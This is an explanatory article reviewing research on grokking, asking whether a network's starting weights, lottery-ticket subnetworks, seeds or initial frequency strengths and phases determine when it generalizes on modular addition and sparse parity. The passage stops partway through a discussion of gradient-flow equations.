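# Do a network's starting weights decide whether, when and how it groks?

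## Grokking, lottery tickets and what a random seed controls

Grokking is generalization that comes long after a neural network has fitted its training set. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start at random values, and training changes them step by step to reduce the network's error on a collection of examples, the training set. A network generalizes when it also gets examples outside that set right, which usually happens at about the same time as it fits the training set. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) described small networks that generalized much later, and named the phenomenon. In the paper's best-known run, a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, learned division modulo 97 from half of the possible questions. It got almost all of these training questions right in under 1,000 steps. It showed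 very little sign of generalizing to the other half before step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to get those questions right.

Two runs of the same program on the same task can generalize at different times and learn different internal solutions. According to lottery-ticket accounts, these differences come from the random starting weights, some of which happen to suit the task.

### Modular addition and the delay

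Most of the evidence comes from networks trained on modular addition. Modulo 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6, and any sum of 7 or more has 7 subtracted from it, so 5 + 4 gives 2. An experimenter might pick 15 of the 49 possible pairs at random for training and keep the other 34 for testing. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, and nothing in the input indicates that 5 lies between 4 and 6. It can therefore fit the training pairs by memorizing 15 answers, which doesn't help it answer the other 34. Published experiments use larger primes. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked modulo 113, which gives 12,769 pairs, and trained on 30% of them.

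In such a run, training accuracy rises early to 100%, while test accuracy stays low over a long plateau and then climbs steeply. *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* (Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2023) defines t_mem as the step at which training accuracy passes a threshold and t_gen as the step at which test accuracy passes the same threshold, which is 95% for modular arithmetic. The ratio t_gen/t_mem measures the delay and is roughly a thousand in the division run. A ratio is more useful here than a difference because slowing all of training by the same factor doesn't change it. But the ratio also falls when a network merely takes longer to memorize, so one needs to see both times.

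The delay appears only within a range of settings. Nanda and colleagues saw immediate generalization when the training set contained 60% or more of the pairs, and none within 40,000 steps when it contained 10% or 20%. Their networks also failed to grok without weight decay (a term that steadily shrinks the weights) or some other regularizer, although Power and colleagues' division run had no weight decay. Comparing seeds is informative only within a single setting that produces the delay.

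### The solution that networks find

Nanda and colleagues analysed a one-layer transformer that had grokked, and found that it adds numbers modulo p by rotating around circles. For a whole-number frequency k, each number a has the angle 2πka/p. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles, and sums wrap around at p because a full turn returns to the same point. Frequencies k and p − k give the same cosines, so there are (p − 1)/2 distinct frequencies, which is three for p = 7 and 56 for p = 113.

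The network's first layer gives the sine and cosine of each angle. The middle layers multiply these and use the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, along with the matching identity for sines, to get the sine and cosine of the summed angle. The last layer scores every candidate answer c with a weighted sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) over the frequencies in use. When c is correct, a + b − c is a multiple of p and every cosine equals 1.

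Take 5 + 4 modulo 7 with k = 1. The number 5 sits at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7 degrees. Together they make 462.9, or 102.9 after removing a full turn, which is exactly where the number 2 sits. Each candidate's score is the cosine of its distance from that point. With equal weights on the frequencies, the scores are:

| Candidate answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 1 and 2 | k = 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
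| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

With one frequency, the right answer already scores highest, but only by 0.38. Adding a second frequency widens the lead to 1.60. The lead from a single frequency is much smaller when p is large. Modulo 113, for example, frequency 14 alone gives the right answer a score of 1 and an answer that is off by 8 a score of 0.998. Frequency 35 gives that same wrong answer a score of −0.990, so a network that uses both frequencies can distinguish it from the right answer.

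Nanda and colleagues' main network used five of its 56 frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Deleting any of the five from its output seriously hurt its performance, while deleting all the others improved it. They then trained four more networks that differed only in seed. One used frequencies 40, 44 and 53, and another used 17, 32, 42 and 51. In this small sample, all five networks had memorized their training pairs by about step 1,400 but generalized at different times.

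The circle is not universal. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, found no such circle in how a transformer with only 11,856 weights encodes digits, even in runs that generalized.

The network also changes during the plateau. Nanda and colleagues measured how well it would do if its output kept only the five frequencies, and this measure began to improve thousands of steps before test accuracy jumped. In their main run, the rotating circuit formed between steps 1,400 and 9,400. Weight decay then removed the memorized answers, and test performance suddenly improved only during this cleanup. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, still gives this account. So t_gen marks the end of a long process, and whatever makes one seed later than another could act at any point in it.

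### How to draw a lottery ticket

The lottery-ticket idea is older than grokking and comes from work on image classifiers. Engineers had long known that they could delete more than 90% of a trained network's weights without losing accuracy, and that networks as thin as this train badly from scratch. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found a way around the second problem:

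1. Draw random starting weights and keep a copy of them.
2. Train the full network.
3. Remove the weights with the smallest absolute values (magnitude pruning), and write down a mask, a list of zeros and ones that says which weights go and which stay.
4. Rewind: set the surviving weights back to the values they had in the copy.
5. Train the thinned network on its own, with the removed weights held at zero.

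Suppose a network has four weights that start at 0.3, −0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and training takes them to 1.2, −0.05, −0.9 and 0.1. Pruning the two with the smallest magnitudes after training leaves the first and third, so the mask is 1, 0, 1, 0 and the pruned network starts from 0.3 and 0.1. Those starting values were set before training, but they were selected using the trained weights. The third weight had the smallest magnitude of the four at the start, and nothing about it then showed that it would be kept.

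Frankle and Carbin hypothesize that a randomly initialized network contains a much smaller subnetwork which, trained alone from its original weights, reaches at least the full network's test accuracy in at most as many steps. They call such a subnetwork a winning ticket. They prune in rounds, for instance removing 20% of the remaining weights each time, because this finds smaller tickets than one large cut. A small digit classifier pruned to 21% of its weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. The same subnetwork did worse when given new random weights, which is their main evidence that the original values matter. On two deeper networks, the method found no winning tickets at the usual learning rate, and adding a gradual warm-up at the start of training fixed this for only one of them.

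### Three claims under one name

These experiments support the weak reading of the hypothesis, which is that a trainable ticket exists. This claim is about what the thinned network can do when trained alone.

On the strong reading, some subnetwork performs well with its random starting weights unchanged. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) supports this with a search procedure called edge-popup, which learns a score for every weight and keeps the highest-scoring ones without altering their values. On a standard set of small images, these untrained subnetworks did as well as a trained dense network once the random network was wide and deep enough. But even 20 weights can be kept or dropped in more than a million combinations. The good subnetwork is present at the start only as one of the many possible selections, and using the training examples to find it is itself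 a kind of learning.

The causal reading says that ordinary training of the full network works by finding a favoured subnetwork and strengthening it. Frankle and Carbin proposed this as a separate, untested conjecture. Nanda and colleagues sketch a version of it for circuits like the rotating one. They suggest that each layer starts as an overlay of many partial circuits. The training signal for the useless ones averages out to zero, while the useful ones get a small, consistent push and grow. As each part of a circuit improves, it makes the other parts more useful. They prefer this explanation to the idea that training finds the solution by chance, because their measurements show steady progress during the plateau. However, they label it speculation and suspect that chance also plays some part.

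Only the causal reading would make the starting weights decisive. If practically every wide network contains a ticket, then seeds that grok early and seeds that grok late both have one, so its existence cannot explain the difference. The causal reading also requires that tickets vary in quality from seed to seed, and that training keep the initial ticket rather than switch to another. Minegishi and colleagues applied the idea to grokking. The masks for their "grokked tickets" come from networks that have already generalized, so they also contain information from after training.

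### What a seed fixes

A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. Researchers often speak as if changing the seed meant changing the starting weights, but it can change a good deal more:

- The starting weights, meaning their particular values. Their overall size, the initialization scale, is a setting that the experimenter chooses.
- The data split. Power and colleagues drew a new training set at random for every run. Even modulo 7 there are more than a trillion ways to pick 15 pairs out of 49.
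- The batch order. Most training computes each step from a small batch of examples, and the seed shuffles which examples arrive when.
- Dropout, where the experimenter uses it. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step.

The order of floating-point operations is another source of variation, although an ordinary seed does not control it. Computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) follows earlier work in separating algorithmic randomness, such as initialization and batch order, from randomness that comes from hardware and software. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) lists much the same sources. Neither includes the data split, presumably because image benchmarks come with a fixed test set, but the split may matter a lot for grokking.

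Rounding differences can change whether a network groks, even when the seed is fixed. With every random choice held fixed, *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports identical results from repeated runs on ordinary processors, but on graphics processors the weights drifted apart within 100 steps. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that extremely small disturbances early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this effect fades quickly as training goes on. In Ootani's grokking experiments, changing only the number of processor threads, and with it the order of summation, flipped the outcome for 49 of 300 seeds. Some went from success to failure and others from failure to success, with no detectable change in the overall success rate.

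Ootani's experiments also show that the word "seed" can mislead. Every run loads the same pretrained weights, so the seeds differ only in data split and batch order. On addition modulo 10, ten seeds still made the jump to generalizing anywhere between epoch 320 and epoch 760 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), a spread that the starting weights cannot explain. The delay between memorizing and generalizing was short in those runs, so they are a weak example of grokking.

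Nanda and colleagues used a design with fewer sources of randomness. Each training step uses every training pair, so there is no batch order to vary, and their main runs have no dropout. Apart from rounding, any difference between two seeds' results must come from the starting weights or, if the seed also redraws it, the data split.

When several sources of randomness remain, an experimenter can give each its own seed and vary one at a time. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) did this for image classifiers. After one epoch, varying initialization, data order and image distortions together gave a standard deviation of 1.33% in test accuracy. Varying any one of them alone reduced the variance by only 25–40% compared with varying all three. *The FID Lottery* (2026) found a similar overlap in an image generator, where initialization alone reproduced 67% of the full standard deviation,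 training noise 77% and data order 51%. Squaring these figures gives shares of the variance, which add up to about 130%. A large spread from varying the starting weights alone therefore doesn't prove that they determine the result, because the same spread might appear when the weights are fixed and something else varies.

The complementary test holds the starting weights fixed and varies the rest. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) describes one version, which trains two copies of a network with different data orders and checks whether the error rises along the straight line between their final weights. According to *Model Merging* (2026), standard vision networks pass this test, meaning the error does not rise, if they are copied after a point early in training, and the sparsest tickets train to full accuracy only in networks that pass. For those networks,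 the weights a short way into training seem to predict the outcome better than the starting weights do.

### Whether, when and which

The starting weights might decide three things about a run. The first is whether it generalizes at all within the training budget. Researchers measure this as a grok-rate, the share of seeds that succeed, which depends on the accuracy they require and the number of training steps they allow. Ootani counts a run as a success at 70% test accuracy. Power and colleagues' famous division run would have counted as a failure under the 100,000-step budget they used for most of their other experiments.

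The seed also affects when a network generalizes. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reran ten settings with five seeds each and found that the standard deviation of the grokking time was 8% of its mean in the median setting. The largest figure, 18%, came from a setting close to the edge of the region where grokking happens. There, chance could decide whether a run grokked within 150,000 steps, which makes it hard to separate whether a network groks from when it does.

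The last is which solution the network ends up with: which frequencies it uses, how many, and whether it rotates around circles at all. The starting weights could determine the frequencies while the data split determines when the network generalizes. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* that the starting weights determine each neuron's frequency, but they mostly study networks trained on every possible pair, where there is no test set and so no delay to explain.

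## The case that a hidden subnetwork sets the timing

The causal reading of the lottery-ticket idea is that a favoured subnetwork exists from the start and training strengthens it. Anyone who holds this view has to explain why the subnetwork has no visible effect for thousands of steps and then suddenly takes over.

### Weak parts that strengthen each other

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022), a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, gives a fuller version of the explanation that Nanda and colleagues later sketched in their paper. It begins with a puzzle about circuits with several parts.

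Its example is the induction circuit, which lets a transformer continue a sequence it has already seen. Suppose the surname Dursley appeared earlier in a text, split into the pieces D, urs and ley, and the network now reads D again. One part of the circuit tags each piece with the piece before it. The other part looks for a piece tagged D, finds urs, and predicts it. Neither part helps without the other, so at the start, when the network has neither, nothing seems to drive training to build either one.

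A part may first have been useful for something else, as a light-sensitive membrane could have been useful before eyes had lenses. The post tests this with random sequences in which only one stretch repeats. The network learned the task even though the tagging part could never have reduced the error by itself, since the piece before the current one doesn't help predict the next piece in these sequences.

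Nanda favours the explanation that random weights already contain weak versions of both parts. For instance, a component that draws equally on all earlier pieces passes on a little information about the previous one. The other part can make slight use of this, and each part then makes the other more useful.

A circuit with two parts shows how this can produce a long wait. Let the parts have strengths u and v, let the circuit's output be uv, and let the correct output be 1. If the error is ½(1 − uv)², gradient descent raises u at the rate v(1 − uv) and v at the rate u(1 − uv), so the push on each part is proportional to the strength of the other. The output then grows as follows:

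| Time | Output if both parts start at 0.01 | Output if both parts start at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Both circuits do almost nothing at first and then improve quickly. Doubling the starting strength moves the halfway point from time 4.6 to 3.9. The wait is roughly log(1/s), where s is the starting strength, so the initial weights do affect the timing, but only a large increase in starting strength shortens the wait much. These times aren't predictions for a real network, where the memorized answers remove most of the error that drives the growth and the optimizer rescales the gradients.

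Daniel Kokotajlo raised two difficulties in the comments. The first is that once the network has memorized its training set, a weak generalizing circuit contributes almost nothing, so it isn't obvious why weight decay doesn't erase it. Nanda replied that the memorizing weights probably shrink while the circuit grows. When he removed one of the circuit's frequencies from the network's output, the harm to its performance on the training set increased smoothly over training, which suggests that the network relied on the circuit more and more. He added that he hadn't looked deeply enough to be confident.

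In the two-part example, weight decay and the push on each part both scale with the circuit's strength, so a circuit that can grow at all can grow from a very small start. With three parts, the push on each part is proportional to the product of the other two, which is 0.0001 if all three start at 0.01. Weight decay at a rate of 0.05 removes 0.0005 in the same time, so the circuit shrinks toward zero. If the parts start at 0.1, the push is about 0.01 and the loss is 0.005, so the circuit grows. In a case like this, the starting weights would determine whether the network ever generalizes, as well as when.

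Kokotajlo also asked how the explanation differs from a random walk, in which the network drifts until a half-formed circuit appears by chance. In both cases, the circuit grows faster once weak versions of all its parts are in place. Nanda agreed that the two are hard to tell apart, because a ticket that exists at the start looks much like one that forms by chance within the first 200 steps. His favourite evidence for a ticket at the start came from another researcher, Eric Michaud, who studied the embedding, the lists of values with which a network represents its input numbers. After training, the embedding's two main directions arrange the numbers in a circle. Michaud projected the starting embedding onto those directions and found that it already looked roughly circular. This suggests that the starting weights are biased towards the final solution, but the comparison is by eye, and it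 doesn't show that a network with a rounder starting embedding groks sooner.

### Starting with the ticket

A more direct test is to give a network the right subnetwork at the start and see whether the delay disappears. Minegishi and colleagues posted such a test in October 2023 and revised it twice, most recently in May 2025.

The networks learned addition modulo 67 from 40% of the 4,489 possible pairs. The main network is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network in which each layer feeds the next. It turns each input number into a list of 500 values, adds the two lists, passes the result through 48 neurons and scores the 67 possible answers. It has about 115,000 weights. Training used AdamW, a common optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, with a weight decay of 1.0. The network fitted its training pairs early but took about 25,000 epochs to reach full test accuracy.

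Because the network adds the two lists, it gives the same answer for 5 + 4 and 4 + 5. About 40% of the test pairs appear in reverse order in the training set, so a network that has only memorized should still get roughly that share of the test right.

To make a grokked ticket, Minegishi and colleagues waited until the network had generalized, removed the 60% of its weights with the smallest magnitudes and reset the rest to their starting values. When they trained this ticket, its test accuracy rose at nearly the same time as the full network's training accuracy had, so the delay almost disappeared.

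This worked only with late masks, and tickets from earlier epochs did not fully generalize. In a one-layer transformer, the change was more gradual. The researchers took masks after 2,000, 6,000, 10,000, 16,000 and 28,000 epochs, and later masks tended to give better test accuracy. The ticket from epoch 10,000 generalized only slightly later than those from epochs 16,000 and 28,000.

The masks also change as test accuracy rises, both in modular addition and in two other tasks. Minegishi and colleagues measure this change with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of weights that both masks keep divided by the number that at least one keeps. If one mask keeps the first and third weights and another keeps the first and fourth, the similarity is one third.

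The amount of pruning also matters. The best pruning rate was 0.7, and at 0.9 the ticket failed. The researchers suggest that light pruning leaves too many redundant connections, while heavy pruning also removes good ones. These tickets are not tiny circuits, since the MLP keeps about 34,500 weights at the best rate.

At a pruning rate of 0.81, the ticket generalized fully without weight decay. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that weight decay serves to find a good structure and becomes redundant once the network has one. That fits the result, but pruning is also an extreme form of shrinkage, since it fixes 81% of the weights at zero. The result also depends on the architecture, because the transformer did not generalize fully without weight decay at any pruning rate. At rates from 0.1 to 0.5, its test accuracy stayed close to chance.

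### Smaller weights or fewer weights

Pruning selects connections, but it also reduces the number of starting weights and their total size, and either reduction might speed up generalization by itself.

When Minegishi and colleagues began, the leading explanation was that a network generalizes once weight decay has shrunk its weights into a suitable range. If so, a ticket might be faster only because it starts closer to that range. To test this, they built dense networks, which keep every connection, and scaled down all the starting weights to match the ticket's total weight size. They matched the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) in one case and the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squares) in another.

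The four-weight network from the earlier pruning example shows why they needed two versions. Its mask keeps the first and third weights:

| Network | Starting weights | L1 norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0.30, −0.50, 0.10, 0.40 | 1.30 | 0.71 |
| Ticket | 0.30, 0, 0.10, 0 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Dense, matched on L1 | 0.09, −0.15, 0.03, 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Dense, matched on L2 | 0.13, −0.22, 0.04, 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

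Both kinds of scaled network generalized somewhat sooner than the original but much later than the ticket. This held across three seeds, and the transformer gave a similar result. In the MLP experiment, all the networks ended with similar L2 norms, so the final norm can't explain why the ticket generalized first.

The second set of controls has the same starting weights and the same pruning rate as the ticket, but different masks. Random pruning chooses the weights by chance. The other three methods choose them before training, with a score for each weight:

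- SNIP multiplies a weight by the gradient of the training error with respect to it, and ignores the sign. This estimates how much the error would change if the weight disappeared. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.1.
- GraSP also uses second derivatives, which describe how the gradient itself changes. It tries to keep the weights that preserve the training signal.
- SynFlow uses no training examples. It favours weights that lie on strong paths through the network, where a path's strength is the product of the absolute weights along it.

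Networks pruned by these three methods all did worse than the full dense network, and in some cases worse than randomly pruned ones. So removing 60% of the weights speeds up generalization only if they are the right weights to remove.

### What remains of "good structure"

Minegishi and colleagues reject weight size and sparsity as sufficient explanations and conclude that the ticket has a good structure, which at first means only whatever the controls lack. To see what this structure is, they plot each neuron's input weights across the 67 possible numbers. By epoch 2,000, these weights already rose and fell at regular intervals in the grokked ticket, while the full network's neurons showed no particular frequency until after it had generalized. The late masks also contain periodic patterns, but the masks from random pruning, GraSP, SNIP and SynFlow do not. For modular addition, a good structure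 is thus a set of connections from which neurons can quickly form the frequencies that the solution needs.

These controls don't fully rule out other explanations. The dense networks match the ticket's norm only at the first step, and the full network's norm rises sharply while it memorizes, so the dense networks and the ticket may soon differ in weight size again. The sparse controls match the ticket's number of weights but not necessarily their size. SNIP's score, for example, favours weights that start out large. In the four-weight network, keeping the two largest starting weights would leave an L1 norm of 0.90, compared with 0.40 for the ticket. Matching the overall pruning rate also doesn't guarantee that each layer loses the same share of its weights as in the ticket. Shuffling the grokked mask within each layer would preserve those shares and destroy only the pattern, so it would isolate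 the effect of structure better than the existing controls do.

Neither a smaller starting norm nor sparsity is enough to remove the delay, but a mask from a network that has generalized is nearly enough. This does not show that a hidden ticket sets the timing in ordinary training, because a mask taken late may reflect what training built rather than what the starting weights contained. The experiment also does not explain why one seed groks sooner than another, since it uses its three seeds only to check that the ticket's advantage recurs. Linking tickets to timing would require measuring the quality of each seed's ticket and showing that seeds with better tickets grok sooner.

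### Pruning a network that has only memorized

Minegishi and colleagues also asked whether a network that had memorized its training data could generalize if they changed only which connections it used. They froze its weights and applied edge-popup, which gives each connection a score, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and adjusts the scores to reduce the training error. If raising a neuron's input would reduce the error, the scores rise for connections that raise it and fall for those that lower it. A dropped connection can return later.

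Edge-popup alone reached a test accuracy of 0.92 at epoch 2,000. Ordinary training with weight decay had reached 1.00 by then, and a combination of the two had reached 0.82 by epoch 600. The weight-decay run was much faster than the main experiment, which took 25,000 epochs, so these speeds can be compared only with each other.

A score of 0.92 is far above the 0.40 or so that a memorizing network should get from mirrored pairs. The frozen weights must therefore have contained most of what a generalizing solution needs, along with other weights that interfered with it. But 0.92 is below the 0.95 that Minegishi and colleagues require to count a network as having generalized.

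The experiment starts from trained weights, so it doesn't show that a strong ticket exists at initialization. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, the rotating circuit began to form almost as soon as memorization was complete. If something similar happened here, edge-popup may have uncovered a partly built circuit by removing the memorized answers around it. Edge-popup would then be doing the same cleanup as weight decay, only faster, and the experiment wouldn't show where the circuit came from.

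### A few neurons that outgrow the rest

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, followed individual neurons through training instead of using a pruning mask to describe a subnetwork. Their task was sparse parity. Every input is a string of 40 values, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of them. The positions of those three are fixed but aren't given to the network. If the values there are 1, −1 and −1, the answer is 1 whatever the other 37 are. There are 9,880 possible sets of three positions, and knowing one or two of the right ones doesn't help predict the answer, because any remaining value can still flip it.

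The network has a single layer of 1,000 neurons and trains on 1,000 random strings. It fits them early, but its test accuracy stays at chance and only later jumps to 100%.

To find the neurons responsible, Merrill and colleagues ranked them by the size of their incoming weights and removed the smallest first. They defined the active subnetwork as the smallest remaining group that gives the same prediction as the full network on every input in a chosen set. This group is large before the jump and shrinks by orders of magnitude when it happens. In five runs, the final groups had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons.

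Three values that are each 1 or −1 have eight possible combinations, so a network can solve the task with one neuron for each combination. Merrill and colleagues also worked out a six-neuron solution, and they speculate that their networks use variants of these two designs. A four-neuron solution also exists, but none of the five runs ended with a group that small, so training doesn't necessarily find the smallest circuit.

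Merrill and colleagues then traced the average norm of the final neurons back through training and compared it with the averages for all the other neurons and for a random group of the same size. The averages were similar until shortly before the jump, when the final neurons began to grow rapidly. The neurons that had been active during memorization grew slightly at first and then shrank. The researchers describe this as a competition between a sparse subnetwork that generalizes and a dense one that does not. They found consistent results with lower weight decay and with a parity of four values.

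This looks like the sudden takeover that Nanda's explanation predicts, but it provides no evidence that the winning neurons had an advantage at the start. Any advantage wasn't in their overall size, though it could have been in the few weights that matter. Each neuron has 40 incoming weights, only three of which connect to relevant positions. If all 40 are the same size, doubling those three raises the neuron's norm by only 11%, and weight decay on the other 37 could offset even that increase. Tracking the three relevant weights separately would show whether the winning neurons were ahead from the start.

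The dense part doesn't purely memorize either. Merrill and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer on modular addition and division. Before grokking, it got almost no unseen division questions right but did better than chance on addition. Its addition accuracy matched the share of test pairs that were training pairs with the two numbers swapped, so it had apparently learned that order doesn't matter long before it learned to add.

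Minegishi and colleagues object that sparse parity is sparse by design, since 37 of the 40 inputs are irrelevant, and present their own study as more general. Their tickets are much less sparse, containing 40% of all connections by default, compared with at most eight of Merrill and colleagues' 1,000 neurons. In both studies, the part of the network that matters changes as the network generalizes, but they don't show that the same kind of subnetwork is responsible.

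Merrill and colleagues' five runs differ in their training strings and batch order as well as their starting weights, so any of these could be why some networks ended with six neurons and others with eight.

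## The case that starting size and phase pick the winning frequencies

Modular addition allows a more direct test than sparse parity, where Merrill and colleagues could identify the winning neurons only after training and then had to trace them back to look for an early advantage. In modular addition, the candidates are the (p − 1)/2 frequencies, and random starting weights already contain some of each. An experimenter can measure every frequency at step 0 and later see which ones the network uses.

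### Why the task prefers no frequency

The sum 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7 stays correct when you multiply every number in it by 3. The 5 becomes 15, which is 1 modulo 7, the 4 becomes 5 and the 2 becomes 6, giving 1 + 5 = 6. The same holds for all 49 sums, so multiplying by 3 only shuffles the rows of the addition table.

It also shuffles the frequencies. A wave of frequency k, evaluated at 3a instead of a, is a wave of frequency 3k. Frequency 1 becomes 3, frequency 2 becomes 6 (which is the same as 1), and frequency 3 becomes 9 (which is the same as 2). When p is prime, some multiplier turns any given frequency into any other.

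A network receives the numbers as separate symbols, and its starting weights for each symbol come from the same random distribution. The shuffled task is therefore exactly as hard as the original, and over many random starts every frequency must win equally often. In a single run, something must favor some frequencies over others. The starting weights, optimization noise and the data split can all do this. The split can do so because multiplying a particular set of 15 training pairs by 3 usually gives a different set.

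If every training step uses the complete table, only the starting weights, apart from rounding and dropout, can determine which frequencies win. But only an experiment can show whether a simple property of those weights, measured before training, predicts the winners.

The symmetry makes single frequencies interchangeable, but not sets of frequencies. For example, no multiplier turns frequencies 1 and 2 modulo 113 into 1 and 3, so one pair may separate right answers from wrong ones better than another. He and colleagues built 128-neuron networks modulo 23 by hand, trying every possible pair of frequencies. The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, averaged 0.60 across pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.09. With all 11 frequencies, the loss was practically zero.

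### Which frequencies survive

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, compare frequencies to species that compete for limited resources. They trained networks on addition modulo 59, which has 29 frequencies. The embedding represents each number by 128 values, and two hidden layers of 100 neurons then compute the answer. Ding and colleagues define a frequency's signal as its total squared strength across the 128 values. All 29 signals are present at the start. After 30,000 training steps, only three to five remain strong, and the rest have shrunk almost to zero.

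Being present at the start can't explain which frequencies survive. If a random embedding has more values per number than there are numbers, it contains a perfect circle for every frequency: one weighted sum of the values gives each number's sine, and another gives its cosine. The network can use these circles. When Ding and colleagues froze random embeddings and trained only the later layers, the test loss was much lower with more than 59 values per number than with fewer. So in their main setup, all 29 frequencies start with a circle the network can use, which is something like a lottery ticket.

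To see what distinguishes the surviving frequencies, they drew ten starting embeddings and trained 50 networks from each. They redrew both the other weights and the training data for every network, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two. They then counted how many of the 50 networks kept each frequency. This survival rate had a correlation of 0.85 with the frequency's starting signal.

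In such an embedding, with 128 normally distributed values per number, the standard deviation of the starting signals is only about 9% of their mean, so fairly small differences at the start were enough to shift the odds of survival. But the correlation describes rates over 50 runs, which average out the luck of each run, so it doesn't mean that the survivors of a single run could be predicted nearly as well. Ding and colleagues note that a large starting signal does not always lead to survival.

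They also changed the signal directly by enlarging or shrinking one arbitrary frequency in a starting embedding before training. A frequency far above the others survived in nearly 100% of runs, and one far below them rarely survived. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the correlation, because frequencies that start out strong by chance may also differ in other ways. However, the differences were larger than a random start would usually produce.

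In another experiment, two randomly chosen frequencies started with sizeable signals and all the others started close to zero. The stronger one always survived, and the weaker one survived more often when its starting signal was larger. Sometimes the network instead revived a frequency that had started near zero. So a large starting signal helps a frequency survive, but it isn't necessary.

Two other starting properties gave weaker results. One is how close the embedding already is to a true circle at a given frequency. Michaud's comparison by eye had suggested that this matters, but Ding and colleagues, including Michaud, could not establish that rounder frequencies survive more often.

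The other factor is how a frequency's signal changes during the first few steps. Weight decay shrinks all the signals, but those that shrink less are more likely to survive. Ding and colleagues trained a classifier to tell survivors from the rest using the starting signal and its change at step 4, and report an accuracy of 83.8%. This may be no better than always predicting that a frequency dies, which would be right 83% of the time if five of 29 frequencies survive and 90% of the time if three do. The paper doesn't report whether the classifier's data had equal numbers of survivors and non-survivors, or whether the classifier was tested on new runs. The change at step 4 also depends on the training data, not only on the starting weights.

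### Keeping only the winners

Ding and colleagues next tested whether the network could learn the task using only the winning frequencies. After an ordinary run, they identified the two strongest final frequencies, removed all the others from that run's starting embedding and trained again. The network reached a loss as low as one ten-millionth with just those two frequencies, and its test loss fell sooner than in the ordinary run. When they kept two randomly chosen frequencies instead, the network had difficulty learning and ended up with at least three.

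No frequency suits the task better than any other, so most of this contrast probably comes from the particular network and its training data. But as with a grokked ticket, Ding and colleagues had to use the finished network to identify which frequencies to keep. The experiment shows that the eventual winners make a good starting point, but not whether differences between ordinary starting weights affect how soon a network generalizes.

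A network left with only its strongest frequency revived others and finished with four. This fits a test on finished networks, in which one frequency alone could not solve the task, two still left a considerable loss, and three brought it close to zero. Frequencies therefore compete but also depend on each other. Ding and colleagues fitted equations in which each signal's growth depends on all the others, and these reproduced the first 1,000 steps well. In these equations, some pairs of frequencies help each other and some pairs hinder each other.

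They chose the first 1,000 steps because the embedding does little except shrink afterwards. The training signal that reaches it peaked around step 100 and was negligible after step 1,000, which left weight decay as the main influence. Although the starting signals influence which frequencies survive, weight decay affects how many do. Without it, all the frequencies survived and the network failed to generalize. As they increased it, the number of survivors gradually fell.

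### How a small lead grows

These experiments show that starting size matters, but not why a small advantage has such a large effect. He et al. offer an explanation for a two-layer network, and it also involves a second property of the starting weights, phase misalignment.

Each neuron in their network has an input weight θ(a) for every number a and an output weight ξ(c) for every possible answer c. Given the inputs x and y, the neuron adds ξ(c)(θ(x) + θ(y))² to the score of each answer c. Any list of p numbers is a constant plus a sum of waves, one for each frequency, so a random neuron starts with every frequency in both its input and output weights. For a given frequency, let α be the size of the input wave and β the size of the output wave. Let φ and ψ be their phases, meaning how far along its cycle each wave is at the number 0.

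The phases matter because of the squaring. When the input weights are a wave with phase φ, squaring θ(x) + θ(y) produces, among other terms, a wave in x + y with phase 2φ. That term carries the information about the sum, and the output weights use it best when their phase, ψ, equals 2φ. The misalignment is D = 2φ − ψ. When D is 0, the frequency raises the correct answer's average score over all pairs. At 90 degrees it leaves that average unchanged, and at 180 degrees it lowers it.

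While all the weights are tiny, the network gives every answer a probability of about 1/p for any input. Training then pushes the correct score up and pushes all the scores down by the same small amount. For a single neuron, this push increases the sum of 2θ(x)θ(y)ξ(x + y) over all pairs. When the weights are written as waves, the products that mix different frequencies add up to zero over all pairs, so the sum equals p²/2 times the sum of α²β cos D over the frequencies. The input size α is squared because both numbers pass through the same input weights.

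He and colleagues study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Each size and phase then changes according to how strongly it affects that sum. With a prime mark for the rate of change, the equations are:

- α′ = 2pαβ cos D
- β′ = pα² cos D
- D′ = −(4β + α²/β) p sin D

In the last equation, the paper prints a minus sign before α²/β in two places, but its separate equations for the two phases and the summary table in its appendix imply a plus.

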